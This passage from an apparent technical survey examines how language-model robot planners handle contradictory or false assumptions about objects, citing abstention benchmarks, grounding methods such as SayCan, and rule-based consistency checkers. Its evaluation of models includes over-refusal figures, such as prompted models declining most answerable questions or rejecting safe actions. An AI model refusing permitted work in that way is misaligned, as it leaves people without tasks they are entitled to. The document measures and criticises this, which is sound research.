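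In practice, a planner's guesses depend on each other, because a planner that has written "the kettle is full" can read that when it writes the next step. Writing down the first guess should therefore make the plan more consistent, but it also carries any mistake through to the end. The calculation shows how contradictions could arise but doesn't estimate how often they do. Guessing can't be the whole explanation, since the models that Farag and colleagues tested failed without having to guess materials or temperatures.

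### Different assumptions in different modules

Even if the planner's text is consistent, other parts of the robot's software may be based on different assumptions. Gramopadhye and colleagues note that many planners output only a verb and a noun, such as "place on, table", and leave the rest to predefined functions. If the object is a cup, the function determines whether it ends up upright or upside down. The plan might involve setting down a full cup of tea, while the function was written for clean cups and turns them over to dry.

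Using a different model for each module could make incompatible assumptions more common. In *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (2025), the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 tended to be right about different physical states. One module might therefore get a fact right that another gets wrong.

STEP provides some evidence of how a single system could make incompatible assumptions about the same object. It estimates the current state from an image, but it proposes actions from the list of earlier actions because including images in the proposal prompt made the proposals worse. The estimated state had about 2.5 errors among its 20 entries when the person handed over early, and almost 5 when they handed over late. A block could therefore be standing according to the list of actions and lying down according to the estimated state. Gramopadhye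 and colleagues didn't count such disagreements, so their frequency is unknown. A checker that read only the planner's steps would miss them, just as it would miss the function that turns the cup over.

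## How often do current planners act on premises that cannot be true?

In the largest published test, Yeke and colleagues gave six VLM planners instructions that a robot should not carry out as given. Overall, the models went ahead with 76% of the instructions that contradicted themselves and 88% of those that rested on a false premise.

These figures are much lower when the prompt allows the planner to refuse. They are also weak evidence about properties such as "full" and "empty", because most contradictions in the test are between actions, such as handing over a block without touching it.

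### How RoboAbstention makes its instructions

The benchmark, RoboAbstention, pairs 6,069 instructions with 1,250 images, 250 from each of five robotics datasets. The correct response to every instruction is to abstain, for one of eight reasons.

| Category | Example | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Missing referent | "Give me the rubber duck", with no duck in view | 1,250 |
| Underspecified intent | "Move that over there" | 1,246 |
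| Missing capability | "Does the orange smell bad?" | 1,067 |
| False premise | "Turn off the monitor", when it is already off | 957 |
| Contradictory | "Give me the red wooden block without touching it" | 837 |
| Ambiguous referent | "Move the wooden block", with several in view | 420 |
| Subjective intent | "Hand me my favorite drink" | 242 |
| Physical infeasibility | "Put the keyboard inside the cup" | 50 |

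Software produced the instructions in three stages. First, Claude Sonnet 4.6 described each image in a fixed format, listing the visible objects with their material, size, location and state, along with some objects that were absent. The software then used rules to search the description for usable cases. For example, "close the drawer" has a false premise if the description lists the drawer as closed, and an object can't go inside a container from a smaller size class. Finally, the software put the objects from each case into one of 171 sentence templates.

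Because the rules are fixed, anyone can trace an instruction back to the entry that produced it. But a wrong entry produces a wrong test case. For example, if Claude recorded a monitor as off when it was on, "turn off the monitor" was a reasonable instruction, and the benchmark penalised models for following it.

GPT-5.4 Mini labeled each response as an action or an abstention, and its labels matched human labels on 97.5% of 200 sample responses. It was instructed to count conditional plans as actions, including a plan to check a cup's temperature and pick it up only if it is cool. That plan would be a good answer for a robot with a temperature sensor, but the benchmark's robot has only a camera and a gripper.

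### Abstention rates

| Model | All instructions | Contradictory | False premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.0% | 36.3% | 28.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.4% | 26.5% | 7.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18.8% | 28.6% | 15.5% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 16.5% | 16.6% | 7.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.9% | 29.0% | 3.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 9.2% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

Five of the six models abstained more often on contradictory instructions than on false premises. One likely reason is that a model can detect a contradiction from the instruction's wording alone, but must compare the instruction with the image to detect a false premise.

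Poor vision doesn't fully explain the missed false premises. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the scene descriptions, which recorded each monitor as off or each drawer as closed, yet as a planner it went ahead with 93% of these instructions. It might read an image differently the second time, but surely not that often. Apparently it could identify an object's state without comparing it with the instruction. RoBERTa had a similar problem in the TRIP experiments.

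Across the six models, planners abstained most often (41%) when the object was missing from the scene, and least often (2.6%) when several objects fitted the description. So if a metal bowl and a plastic one are on the counter and the user wants "the bowl" in the microwave, these planners would probably choose one without asking.

RoboAbstention has no human scores for comparison, but *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports some for a related test, which uses questions that a robot can't answer from what it has seen. Some of the questions presuppose something false, such as "What material is the teddy bear on the bed?" when there is no bear. People recognised 94% of the questions with false premises, Gemini 2.5 Pro 40% and GPT-5 13%.

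### What planners do with a contradiction

Yeke and colleagues had GPT-5.4 Mini sort GPT-5.4's failures to abstain into groups. In the largest group, with 964 responses, the model chose arbitrarily between possible targets. Two smaller groups are closer to contradictions between assumptions.

In a "conflict workaround" (180 responses), the planner ignores one of the incompatible demands and produces an ordinary plan. For example, if a user asks the robot to pour soup out of a jar while keeping the lid on, the planner might drop the second demand, open the jar and pour. That plan is internally consistent, so a checker can detect the problem only by comparing the plan with the instruction.

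Responses in other groups evaded the conflict in different ways. One placed an object on "the table area of the tray" to satisfy a demand that it be in two places at once. Another used a cloth to push a cup that the robot was not supposed to touch. The cloth may be a good solution, and a robot could similarly use a tray to hand over a block without touching the block. Under Hou and colleagues' definition, a task with such a solution is not premise-conflicting. RoboAbstention counts these responses as failures, so its rates probably overstate how often planners act on impossible demands.

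In an "unsupported state assumption" (134 responses), the planner invents a state for an object and acts on it. In Yeke and colleagues' example, the planner states that a door is already open and then opens it. This is a contradiction between object properties, because the door must be closed before it can be opened. Other responses in the group may not contain a contradiction, since a planner can also invent a state and act consistently with it, though the plan may still be wrong.

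The two groups make up about 6% of the 5,289 instructions that GPT-5.4 acted on. This share depends on the mix of categories in the benchmark, and a language model drew the boundaries between groups, so it isn't an estimate of how often plans contain contradictions.

### More reasoning, or permission to refuse

GPT-5.4 Mini's overall abstention rate fell from 14.2% without reasoning to 9.8% at the highest reasoning setting. On contradictory instructions, the rate was almost the same at those two settings, 16.8% and 17.2%, but peaked at 22.0% at the low setting.

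Nearly all of the overall drop came from instructions that were underspecified or referred to missing objects. Yeke and colleagues suggest that extra deliberation helps a model construct plausible plans and workarounds. That fits the pattern, because a model can guess at a missing object or destination. The results give little reason to expect more reasoning to hurt, or to help much, with contradictions.

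Changing the prompt had a much larger effect. The standard prompt told each model to say what it would do to complete the task, and did not mention refusing or asking a question. Yeke and colleagues added a policy on when to abstain, a set of examples, or both to this prompt and tested the changes on a subset of 1,000 instructions.

| Prompt | GPT-5.4 Mini | Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
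| Standard | 15.4% | 18.2% |
| With abstention policy | 88.3% | 90.8% |
| With examples | 76.0% | 90.5% |
| With both | 88.6% | 93.6% |

With both additions, Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 abstained on 99% of the contradictory instructions. This suggests that models in the main test often acted because the prompt didn't say they could decline, so their low abstention rates there don't show that they can't recognise a contradiction.

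However, the policy described all eight of the benchmark's categories, and the examples included one for each. The results therefore show how well the models find the kinds of faults that the prompt describes. A real kitchen may produce conflicts that the prompt doesn't list.

Yeke and colleagues didn't measure how often the prompted models also refuse instructions they could carry out. The correct response to all 6,069 instructions is to abstain, so a planner that refused everything would score 100%.

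Wu and colleagues measured needless abstention, though for questions instead of instructions. They paired 1,636 unanswerable questions with 1,636 answerable ones. When they prompted a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to abstain where necessary, it abstained on 76% of the unanswerable questions, up from 29%. But its precision, the share of its abstentions that were correct, fell from 77% to 57%. Because the two sets are the same size, these figures imply that it also abstained on about 58% of the answerable questions, up from about 9%.

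Another system in the same study explores a building before answering. When given a detailed prompt about abstention, it declined to answer 99.5% of the unanswerable questions, but also practically all of the answerable ones. It would have scored almost perfectly on a test like RoboAbstention. Larger and newer models may well be better at telling the two kinds of question apart, but we can't determine that from an abstention rate of 94%.

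Training has a similar problem. After Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B to abstain, it caught 83% of the unanswerable questions with 89% precision. A version trained without images did about as well, so the model had mostly learned which wordings go with unanswerable questions. RoboAbstention's templates could allow the same shortcut.

A benchmark has to mix feasible and impossible instructions to measure both kinds of error in planners. *A Persian Vision-Language-Action Dataset and Benchmark* (Pourasghari, Sadidpour and Roustaei, 2026) does this, using photographs of homes and offices. But only 13 of its 258 instructions are impossible, too few to show reliably how often a planner fails to recognize one.

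### When the scene lacks what the task needs

Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *HEAL*, tested 12 models on mismatches between a task and a scene. Each model received an instruction and a written list of objects with their current and possible states. It had to output the goals of the task, such as the soap being inside the washing machine. Starting from tasks in two household simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR, Chakraborty and colleagues created 2,574 samples by making four kinds of change:

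- **Distractor injection** mentions an absent object in the instruction, such as a printer in a task about putting books on a shelf.
- **Object removal** deletes something from the scene that the task needs.
- **Synonym substitution** renames objects in the scene, so that a "bucket" becomes a "pail".
- **Scene-task contradiction** replaces the objects in the scene with those of an unrelated one, so that nothing the task needs is there.

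The first and third changes leave the task feasible. After the other two, the correct response is to produce no plan. "Contradiction" here means that objects the task needs are missing, not that their properties clash.

Scene-task contradictions caused the most errors for nearly every model. In VirtualHome, GPT-4o's goals mentioned 61% of the missing objects, compared with 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 20% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best model. The rates were lower in BEHAVIOR, where instructions specify which object goes where. VirtualHome instructions can be as vague as "write an email", so the model must infer what is needed.

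Some of the models' written reasoning shows how a false premise gets into a plan. One small model wrote that the washing machine wasn't on the list of objects but was implied, because the task involved loading clothes into it. It used the instruction as evidence of what was in the room. Gemini 2.5 Flash also did worse with its reasoning mode on, mentioning 62% of the missing objects in VirtualHome, compared with 47% with it off. In the RoboAbstention results, more reasoning likewise reduced abstention over missing objects.

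A model could also avoid mentioning absent objects without detecting that the task was impossible. Among responses to scene-task contradictions that mentioned no absent objects, Gemini 2.0 Flash refused or returned an empty plan in 74%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 66% and Llama-3.3-70B in only 19%. The remaining responses substituted a different action. In one case, a model told to turn on a washing machine in a bathroom without one planned to turn on the shower. Checking that every object in the plan exists would not catch this, because the shower exists.

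Chakraborty and colleagues then gave three of the smaller models feedback and had them try again. The feedback was either general (that the response didn't match the scene) or specific (which objects were absent). For Qwen-14B, specific feedback reduced mentions of distractors from 73% to 0.3%. It reduced mentions of missing objects in scene-task contradictions only from 71% to 42%, compared with 55% after general feedback. After specific feedback, the other two models' rates on scene-task contradictions were still 25% and 35%.

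The difference is probably because a plan for shelving books still works after the model deletes the printer, but deleting every absent object from a laundry plan leaves nothing. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to a basic inability to recognise impossible tasks, but their feedback also ended by asking the model to refine its answer and didn't mention that it could return no plan. Given how much permission to refuse mattered in RoboAbstention, this wording may account for some of those errors.

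### Tests of object properties

Neither benchmark isolates contradictions between properties. Chakraborty and colleagues list attributes among the kinds of error they did not explore. They do check the states in a model's goals, but only for values the simulator doesn't allow, such as an "arranged" chair. A goal that treats a full jug as empty would pass if the simulator allows "empty" as a state.

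RoboAbstention's rules cover only part of the problem. They count a premise as false when the requested state already holds. If the jug is empty, "empty the jug" counts but "pour me a glass from the jug" doesn't, although only the second is impossible. The scene descriptions include materials, but no rule compares an object's material with what an action requires. Temperature isn't a recorded state and appears only as something the robot can't sense, so RoboAbstention treats a request for "the warm cup" as a case of missing capability.

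CAPSafe comes closer. Farag and colleagues built its test of single actions by editing the properties in household scenes that make an action dangerous. Wiping a stove burner, for example, is safe only if the burner is cool. Models had to label 1,000 actions, half of them safe and half unsafe, so the test can detect both missed dangers and false alarms.

| Model | Unsafe actions accepted | Safe actions rejected |
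|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-pro | 0.8% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.6% | 16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.6% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.2% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.6% | 10.4% |

These models accepted far fewer bad actions than the planners in RoboAbstention, but the tasks were very different. Farag and colleagues asked whether an action was safe and reminded the models about safety, while the standard RoboAbstention prompt was a request for a plan. Gemini-3-pro rejected nearly all the unsafe actions, but it also rejected almost a quarter of the safe ones.

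CAPSafe compares an action with the facts about an object. It doesn't test what happens when an instruction or plan contains a false claim about those facts, such as calling a hot burner cool. The plans in SIMMER, the cooking benchmark by Lu and colleagues, contain contradictory states, but the recipes are feasible, so the contradictions come from the planner. Hou and colleagues include incompatible states in their instructions, but they test VLAs, not planners.

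A direct test would use pairs of instructions that differ in one property of an object. "Warm the soup in this ceramic bowl in the microwave" should lead to a plan, and the same sentence with "steel" should lead to a question or a refusal. Comparing the planner's responses to each pair would measure both missed contradictions and needless refusals. Nobody seems to have published such a test for planners.

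### Newer models

There also don't seem to be published results on RoboAbstention or HEAL for models released since mid-2026, so the rates above may be out of date. The closest evidence is from *Evaluating Long-Horizon Robot Planning under Uncertainty* (Muriki, Aravindan and colleagues, 2026), which tested three planners based on GPT-5.6 Luna in 1,350 simulated household episodes. The best planner, which chose each action after seeing the result of the previous one, fully succeeded in 45.3% of its episodes.

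In some episodes the false premise came from the robot's own memory, which might place a jug on the dining table when it was in the fridge. The best planner scored 0.71 with an accurate memory and 0.52 with an outdated one, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines task completion with efficiency. The other two planners did slightly better with the outdated memory, and Muriki and colleagues couldn't establish why.

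In other episodes an object was absent and had no substitute. The best planner scored 14 percentage points lower than in the ordinary scenes, and in some failed runs it kept returning to places it had already searched. But the scoring left out any requirement that depended on the absent object, so the scores don't show how often the planners detected that part of the task was impossible.

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) suggests that robot benchmarks contain so few impossible tasks because developers need demonstrations to train on, so they usually choose tasks that a robot can complete. The paper proposes choosing tasks based on what people need instead, which would also test whether a robot recognizes when it cannot do a task. For example, to reach a ceiling bulb, a humanoid robot could fetch a step stool, but a robot on wheels should ask for help.

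## Can a model grounded in the scene keep false assumptions out of the plan?

A model grounded in the scene can remove many false assumptions about things the camera shows, such as an apple that isn't there or a drawer that is already closed. It is less reliable about material and mass, and an ordinary image often doesn't show what a container holds or how hot it is. Even with better vision, a model that scores one step at a time can approve every step of a plan that contradicts itself.

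In the basic arrangement, a language model proposes what the robot should do, and a *grounding model* scores or corrects the proposal according to what is true or possible in the scene.

### SayCan

The best-known early version is SayCan, which Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, built for a kitchen robot. Asked to help with a spilled drink, a language model may suggest a vacuum cleaner, which is useless if there isn't one in the room. SayCan restricts the robot to a fixed list of skills and picks the next one by this rule:

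π\* = argmax over π in Π of p(c_π | s, ℓ_π) × p(ℓ_π | i)

- i is the user's instruction, and s is the current state of the robot and the scene.
- Π is the list of skills, and π is one of them.
- ℓ_π is the skill's description in words, such as "pick up the sponge".
- c_π is the event that the robot completes the skill.
- p(ℓ_π | i) is the language model's probability that this description is the right next step. It measures usefulness.
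- p(c_π | s, ℓ_π) is the chance that the robot completes the skill from the current state.

The chance of success comes from a value function, a model that predicts future reward. In training, the reward was 1 if the robot completed the skill and 0 if it didn't, so the predicted reward can serve as a probability of success. To use invented numbers, "pick up the mop" might score 0.6 for usefulness but only 0.02 for success because no mop is in view, for a product of 0.012. "Pick up the sponge" might score 0.3 and 0.9, for a product of 0.27, so the robot picks up the sponge. SayCan then adds that step to the language model's prompt and scores every skill again, until the highest-scoring option is "done".

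Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions with PaLM, a Google language model. In a mock kitchen, human raters judged 84% of the plans correct, and the robot completed 74% of the tasks. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. Without the value functions, only 67% of the plans were correct.

The gain was largest for 11 instructions that tested whether the system understood the current state. These were instructions such as "Put the coke on the counter", given when the task was at different stages of completion. The value functions raised the number of correct plans from two to seven (18% to 64%). The sample is tiny, but this part of the experiment is the closest to the problem of false assumptions about objects.

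However, the value function estimates whether the robot can complete a skill, and says nothing about whether it should.

### Grounded Decoding

SayCan has to score every skill on its list, which becomes slow when the list is long. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Grounded Decoding*, applied the same idea to tokens, the words or parts of words that a language model produces one at a time:

p(w₁…w_N | s, i) ∝ ∏ₙ p_LLM(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁, i) × p_G(w₁…wₙ | s)

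Here wₙ is the nth token of a command, N is the number of tokens, and s and i are the state and the instruction, as before. ∝ means "is proportional to", and ∏ₙ means the product of the terms for all N tokens. The language model supplies p_LLM, the probability of the next token given the instruction and the tokens so far. The grounding model supplies p_G, which measures how well the command so far fits the scene.

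Suppose the planner has written "put the bowl in the". The language model might give "microwave" a probability of 0.7 and "oven" 0.2. If the microwave is full and the oven is empty, the grounding model might give them 0.1 and 0.8. Multiplying the two models' values gives 0.07 for "microwave" and 0.16 for "oven", so the next word is "oven".

The formula assumes that the instruction and the scene are independent, that they remain independent given the command, and that all commands are equally likely beforehand. The first assumption is doubtful, since people mostly ask for things they can see. The formula also means that the grounding model never receives the instruction. If a user calls a hot pan cold, the grounding model can't detect the error unless the language model copies "cold" into the command.

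Several grounding models can work together, because their scores can simply be multiplied. The experiments used models for what the robot could do, what was safe and what the user preferred. These are the success rates with beam search, which keeps several candidate commands open while writing:

| Task | Language model alone | With grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Packing boxes | 11% | 78% |
| Arranging letters (new tasks) | 19% | 41% |
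| Arranging blocks and bowls (new tasks) | 28% | 50% |
| Hard 2D mazes | 54% | 88% |

In a real kitchen, a variant that combined Grounded Decoding with SayCan planned correctly for 58% of ambiguous requests, such as "bring me the fruit", compared with 33% for SayCan alone. Both planned correctly for 85% of requests that named the object. In a direct comparison of token use, SayCan succeeded more often than the simplest version of Grounded Decoding, 64% to 50%, but used 114 times as many tokens. Grounded Decoding with beam search reached 60% using about four times as many tokens as the simplest version.

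The safety model only matched words, giving a score near zero to any command containing "knife" or "red", because knives and red boxes stood for hazards. A similar rule could forbid commands that contain both "steel" and "microwave", but it would miss the five-step plan for the leftovers, because step 1 mentions the steel bowl and step 2 just says "put it in the microwave". Huang and colleagues left open whether anyone could build a capable grounding model for general use.

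### Asking a VLM about properties

A grounding model can give the planner a description of an object instead of scoring commands. Gao, Sarkar and colleagues (2023) trained a VLM to do this in *Physically Grounded Vision-Language Models for Robotic Manipulation*. They used PhysObjects, a dataset of 39,600 crowd-sourced and 417,000 automated annotations for images of household objects. The annotations cover mass, fragility, deformability, material, transparency, contents, whether a container can carry liquid and whether it is sealed. Temperature isn't included, and contents are included only if they are clearly visible.

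The automated annotations apply to whole categories of objects, so a model learns little from them about exceptions such as a steel soup bowl. Gao and colleagues therefore tested mainly on the crowd workers' annotations, which mostly depend on the individual object. They tested the VLM, InstructBLIP, before and after fine-tuning, along with a language model that received only the name of the object's category.

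| Property | Category name, no image | VLM before fine-tuning | VLM after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 73.9% | 67.1% | 84.6% |
| Contents | 50.9% | 35.1% | 83.3% |
| Mass (which of two is heavier) | 73.3% | 62.2% | 80.0% |
| Fragility (which of two is more fragile) | 64.9% | 78.4% | 94.6% |
| Sealed or not | 80.6% | 74.2% | 87.1% |

Before fine-tuning, the VLM was less accurate at judging material from a picture than the language model was at guessing it from the word "bowl" or "bottle". After fine-tuning, the VLM was more accurate, but by only 11 points.

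Gao and colleagues then let GPT-4 query the VLM about the objects in a scene before writing a plan. Across 51 tasks, GPT-4 produced correct plans for 33.3% without a VLM, 56.9% with the original VLM and 88.2% with the fine-tuned one. The fine-tuned VLM helped most with tasks that combined several properties, such as finding a metal container that can hold water. It raised the score on these from 27.8% to 94.4%, while the original VLM left it unchanged. On a real robot arm, success rose from four tasks in ten to nine in ten. The movements were arranged so that only bad plans could cause failures.

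This is good evidence that false beliefs about properties cause bad plans and that correcting those beliefs improves the plans. But in most of the example tasks, the robot sorts objects by their properties, such as moving everything that isn't plastic to the side. These tasks don't test whether a bowl that is suitable at one step is still suitable three steps later. The model also only compares the masses of objects, so the planner can't use it to determine whether an object is too heavy to lift.

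### How well current VLMs judge properties

InstructBLIP is old, and newer VLMs know far more about everyday objects. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 still show large differences between properties.

*VLMaterial* (Zhu and Chen, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL on photographs of 41 everyday objects. All three models identified every object's category, but they got the material right for only 76%, 73% and 68% of the objects, respectively. The difference between the first two is a single object. The models often mistook shiny metal for ceramic, plastic or mirrored glass, so the enamelled steel bowl mistaken for ceramic is a realistic case.

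Repeating a query may not reveal a false assumption about an object. In a check of 100 repeated queries per object, a VLM called one transparent plastic cup glass every time, so a robot that took agreement between answers as a sign of confidence would have accepted the wrong material. Zhu and Chen added a radar sensor, which responds to a material's electrical properties instead of its appearance. In a larger set of trials that included deliberate lookalikes, this raised accuracy from 79% for the VLM alone to 96%.

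*Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. The best model came close to human accuracy at recognising materials in 3D scenes, even when both the object and its surroundings changed. Reflective surfaces and lookalikes caused many of the errors in Zhu and Chen's test, so the results may differ mainly because the tests used different objects.

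**Mass.** *PhysQuantAgent* (Yokomizo, Miyanishi et al., 2026) tested mass estimates on about 300 objects that a robot could grasp. The score is the smaller of the true and estimated masses divided by the larger, so a perfect estimate scores 1, and an estimate of half or double the true mass scores 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.721 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.778. Marking up the image, for example with the object's measured size, raised these averages to as much as 0.754 and 0.806.

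For example, the full jug from the earlier calculation needs a grip force of 13.5 N per finger. If the robot estimates the jug's mass at 77.8% of its true value, it sets the force to 10.5 N and the jug slips. A 30% safety margin would just cover that error, but not individual errors larger than the average.

Kichler, Bagon and Sheinin (2025) point out in *Learning to See Inside Opaque Liquid Containers using Speckle Vibrometry* that a vision system can recognise a can of Coke but can't tell whether it is full. Their system finds out by measuring tiny vibrations on the can's surface. In *VLA-Touch* (2025), the robot lifts a cup slightly and reads a touch sensor, with reference forces of about 0.55 for an empty cup and 1.1 for a full one. Both methods add a measurement that the camera doesn't provide.

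Without such a sensor, a planner can at least avoid treating a guess as a fact. In *Seeing is Believing* (2025), the VLM answers one question about whether it knows if a container is empty and another about what it believes. If it doesn't know, the planner can treat the contents as unknown.

**Temperature.** An ordinary image gives only indirect clues to temperature, such as steam or a lit burner. *ThermEval* (Shrivastava, Goel and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 VLMs on about 55,000 questions about thermal images, which record heat. The models consistently failed at reasoning about temperature and often gave stock answers, such as 36.8 °C for a person. The temperature questions were about people's faces and chests, so the results may not apply to pans. A robot with a thermal camera can read temperatures directly in software, so it doesn't need a VLM to interpret the image's colours.

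### Adding what the planner lacks

Even perfect vision doesn't help if the planner doesn't know which properties matter. *Language-Augmented Symbolic Planner for Open-World Task Planning* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduces LASP, which repairs a planner whose written preconditions are incomplete.

In one example, the robot has to heat milk, but the pouring action lacks the precondition that its target can hold liquid. The planner therefore tells the robot to pour the milk onto a sandwich. LASP gives a language model a description of the mess, and the repair goes as follows:

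1. The language model suggests possible causes.
2. It states a missing precondition in words: the target must be a container.
3. It checks whether the planner already has a property that can express this. If not, LASP adds one and looks up its value for each object.
4. It translates the precondition into PDDL.
5. If no known object meets the new condition, it picks one from the surroundings, here a cup.
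6. The planner searches for a new plan.

LASP can add temperature in the same way. In two test cases, it had to discover that the robot may pick up only objects below its temperature limit, and that a glove would help. Over five runs of each case, LASP succeeded in 100% of the attempts to heat a sandwich and 85% of those to heat milk. Inner Monologue, in which a language model rewrites the plan after an error, succeeded in 20% of the attempts at each task.

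The new precondition stays in the planner, so it applies to every later plan. But LASP learns only from errors, and the first error with a steel bowl could damage the oven. Chen and colleagues also assumed that the environment supplies the true value of every property. The measurements of material and mass show that this assumption is optimistic.

### Comparing the scene with past successes

A robot can also learn what a scene should look like before each action. *Towards Failure-Resilient Lifelong Learning Agents through Scene Graph-Guided Proactive Replanning* (Yu, Chae and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks the scene just before every subtask. The system turns camera and depth images into a scene graph, a network of objects, their states (such as "open" or "empty") and their relations (such as "inside"). It then compares this graph with stored graphs from earlier times when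 the scene suited the same subtask.

If the match is close enough, the robot proceeds. Otherwise, GPT-4o classifies the difference as harmless or harmful. The system stores the scene as another acceptable one if the difference is harmless, and makes a new plan if it is harmful. In one case, the system intervened before the robot put sliced lettuce into a bowl of wine.

On 100 simulated failure scenarios, the system completed 72% of the tasks, compared with 47% when GPT-4o inspected the images directly. On 150 scenarios that Yu and colleagues made themselves, the figures were 79% and 50%. The advantage was less clear in 30 real-world failures. GPT-4o detected 77% of them from scene graphs and 57% from images, but when its prompt also listed the objects, it detected 83% and 80%. All these scenarios contained a failure, so they don't show how often the system would interrupt a sound plan.

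It is also risky to judge a plan safe because it resembles past successes. If the scene graph lists a steel bowl only as "bowl", it can look the same as the graphs from earlier runs with ceramic bowls. The robot would then find a close match and start the microwave without consulting GPT-4o. As the system stores more successes, it skips GPT-4o more often.

### Good steps in a contradictory plan

All these methods can improve a single step, but that isn't enough to keep false assumptions out of the plan. As an illustration, here are invented scores that SayCan's rule might give the plan for the leftovers. Each step is the best option available at its turn.

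| Step | Usefulness | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pick up the steel bowl | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| 2. Put it in the microwave | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| 3. Close the door and run the microwave | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| 4. Take the bowl out | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| 5. Hand it to the father | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

No score looks suspicious, because the user asked for each of these things and the robot is physically able to do them. Yet the plan needs the bowl to be both steel and non-metal, and later both hot and cool. Multiplying the five chances of success gives 67%, which estimates how often the robot would complete all the movements but doesn't measure whether the assumptions are consistent.

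Scoring the assumptions themselves would be better, but it wouldn't remove the problem. Suppose an opaque jug is equally likely to be full or empty. One step lays it on its side on a shelf, which is safe only if it is empty. A later step pours a glass of water from it, which works only if it is full, and nothing fills it in between. Each assumption has a probability of 0.5, and multiplying them gives the plan a 25% chance of working. But the plan never works, because the two assumptions can't both be true. Scoring each assumption separately can miss this conflict even when every score is accurate.

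A grounding model that also scored safety would catch some of these false assumptions. If it recognised the steel and applied the rule against microwaving metal, it could give step 3 a score of 0.01, and the robot would stop with the bowl in the microwave and the power off. The robot would lose a minute or two, and nobody would be harmed. This works because the bowl's material doesn't change and is often visible to the camera, and because the check comes before the dangerous step.

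### Does rescoring after each step solve this?

SayCan doesn't commit to all five steps in advance. It chooses one, acts, takes a new image and rescores its options, so a change in an object's state often affects the next choice. If the robot empties a glass jug into a pot, the next image shows an empty jug, and the system has no reason to treat it as full.

The reply fails when the new state is invisible. A steel bowl looks the same at 20 °C and at 90 °C, so a value function that relies on an ordinary camera would give the handover 0.90 in both cases. The language model might still give the handover a lower usefulness score, because its prompt includes the earlier steps, and a bowl that has just been in a running microwave is probably hot. But this depends on the language model tracking the bowl's state, which planners often fail to do, as the cooking plans in SIMMER showed. A safe alternative,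 such as waiting or fetching a tray, would also have to be on the robot's list of skills.

Rescoring also fails when the harm happens before the robot next checks the scene. The robot may find the oven already damaged when it checks after step 3, or a hand already burnt when it checks after step 5. SayCan gets feedback only when it chooses a skill, so it can't respond if a jug starts slipping while the robot is carrying it across the kitchen. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that SayCan doesn't react easily when a skill fails despite a high score. Yu and colleagues' system often recovers from a dropped or misplaced object by noticing it at the start of the next subtask. This helps if the object is an apple, but much less if it is a wine glass, because the glass may already be broken.

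Beam search in Grounded Decoding doesn't look far enough ahead either, because it compares wordings of the next command, not sequences of steps. To find both clashes before the robot touches the bowl, software has to track the bowl's state through the whole plan, either in a simulated copy of the kitchen or with written statements such as "after step 3, the bowl is hot".

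## How can a rule-based checker prove that a plan contradicts itself?

A rule-based checker turns the plan, and what the robot knows about each object, into logical statements. It can prove that the plan contradicts itself by showing that no possible situation makes all the statements true. The proof depends on having the right statements, so the checker can't find the conflict over the steel bowl if nobody recorded that the bowl is steel, or if nobody wrote a rule against metal in microwaves.

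### The algorithm

The checker works in five steps:

1. Extract the facts about each object and record where each one came from, such as the instruction, the camera or the plan.
2. Add general rules about which properties exclude each other, what follows from what, and what is unsafe.
3. Go through the plan in order and test each step's preconditions against the current state.
4. Apply the step's effects to the state and carry everything else forward.
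5. If a precondition conflicts with the state, find the smallest set of statements that can't all be true, and report it with the sources.

The third and fourth steps are the standard way to interpret a PDDL plan, as *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) explains. Testing preconditions this way takes little computation. *SAGE* (2026) describes a planner that runs a rule-based check before every action. The check takes time proportional to the length of the plan and makes no calls to a language model. It raised the share of steps that succeeded in a simulator by up to 11 percentage points for a planner with no other safeguards, but by only 2 points for SAGE's own planner, which already checks its plans internally. SAGE's example of a precondition is that the robot must find an object before picking it up, so these results provide little evidence about how well the check handles preconditions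 involving material or heat.

The last step requires an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic statements can all be true at once. A programmer can label each statement in Z3, a widely used solver. If the statements conflict, Z3 returns the labels of a conflicting subset, known as an *unsat core*. Labels such as "instruction: steel bowl" and "safety rule: no metal in microwave" would let the robot explain what is wrong.

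An unsat core can contain statements that play no part in the conflict. To trim it, the checker removes one statement and runs the solver again. If the rest still conflict, it leaves that statement out; otherwise it puts the statement back. After the checker has tried every statement, removing any one of those left would resolve the conflict. The set is "smallest" only in this sense, because a different conflict may involve fewer statements.

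*Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026) tested a similar algorithm on text. Language models answered groups of related questions about 390 cases, such as scheduling problems. Software translated each answer into logic and added it to the earlier ones. If the solver found a conflict, the model received the unsat core and revised its answers. The share of groups with fully consistent answers rose from 56% to 94%.

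The accuracy of individual answers hardly changed. This matters for robots because the easiest way to restore consistency may be to discard a true statement. Recording each statement's source lets software protect the safety rules and measured facts and revise only the plan.

### The steel bowl in logic

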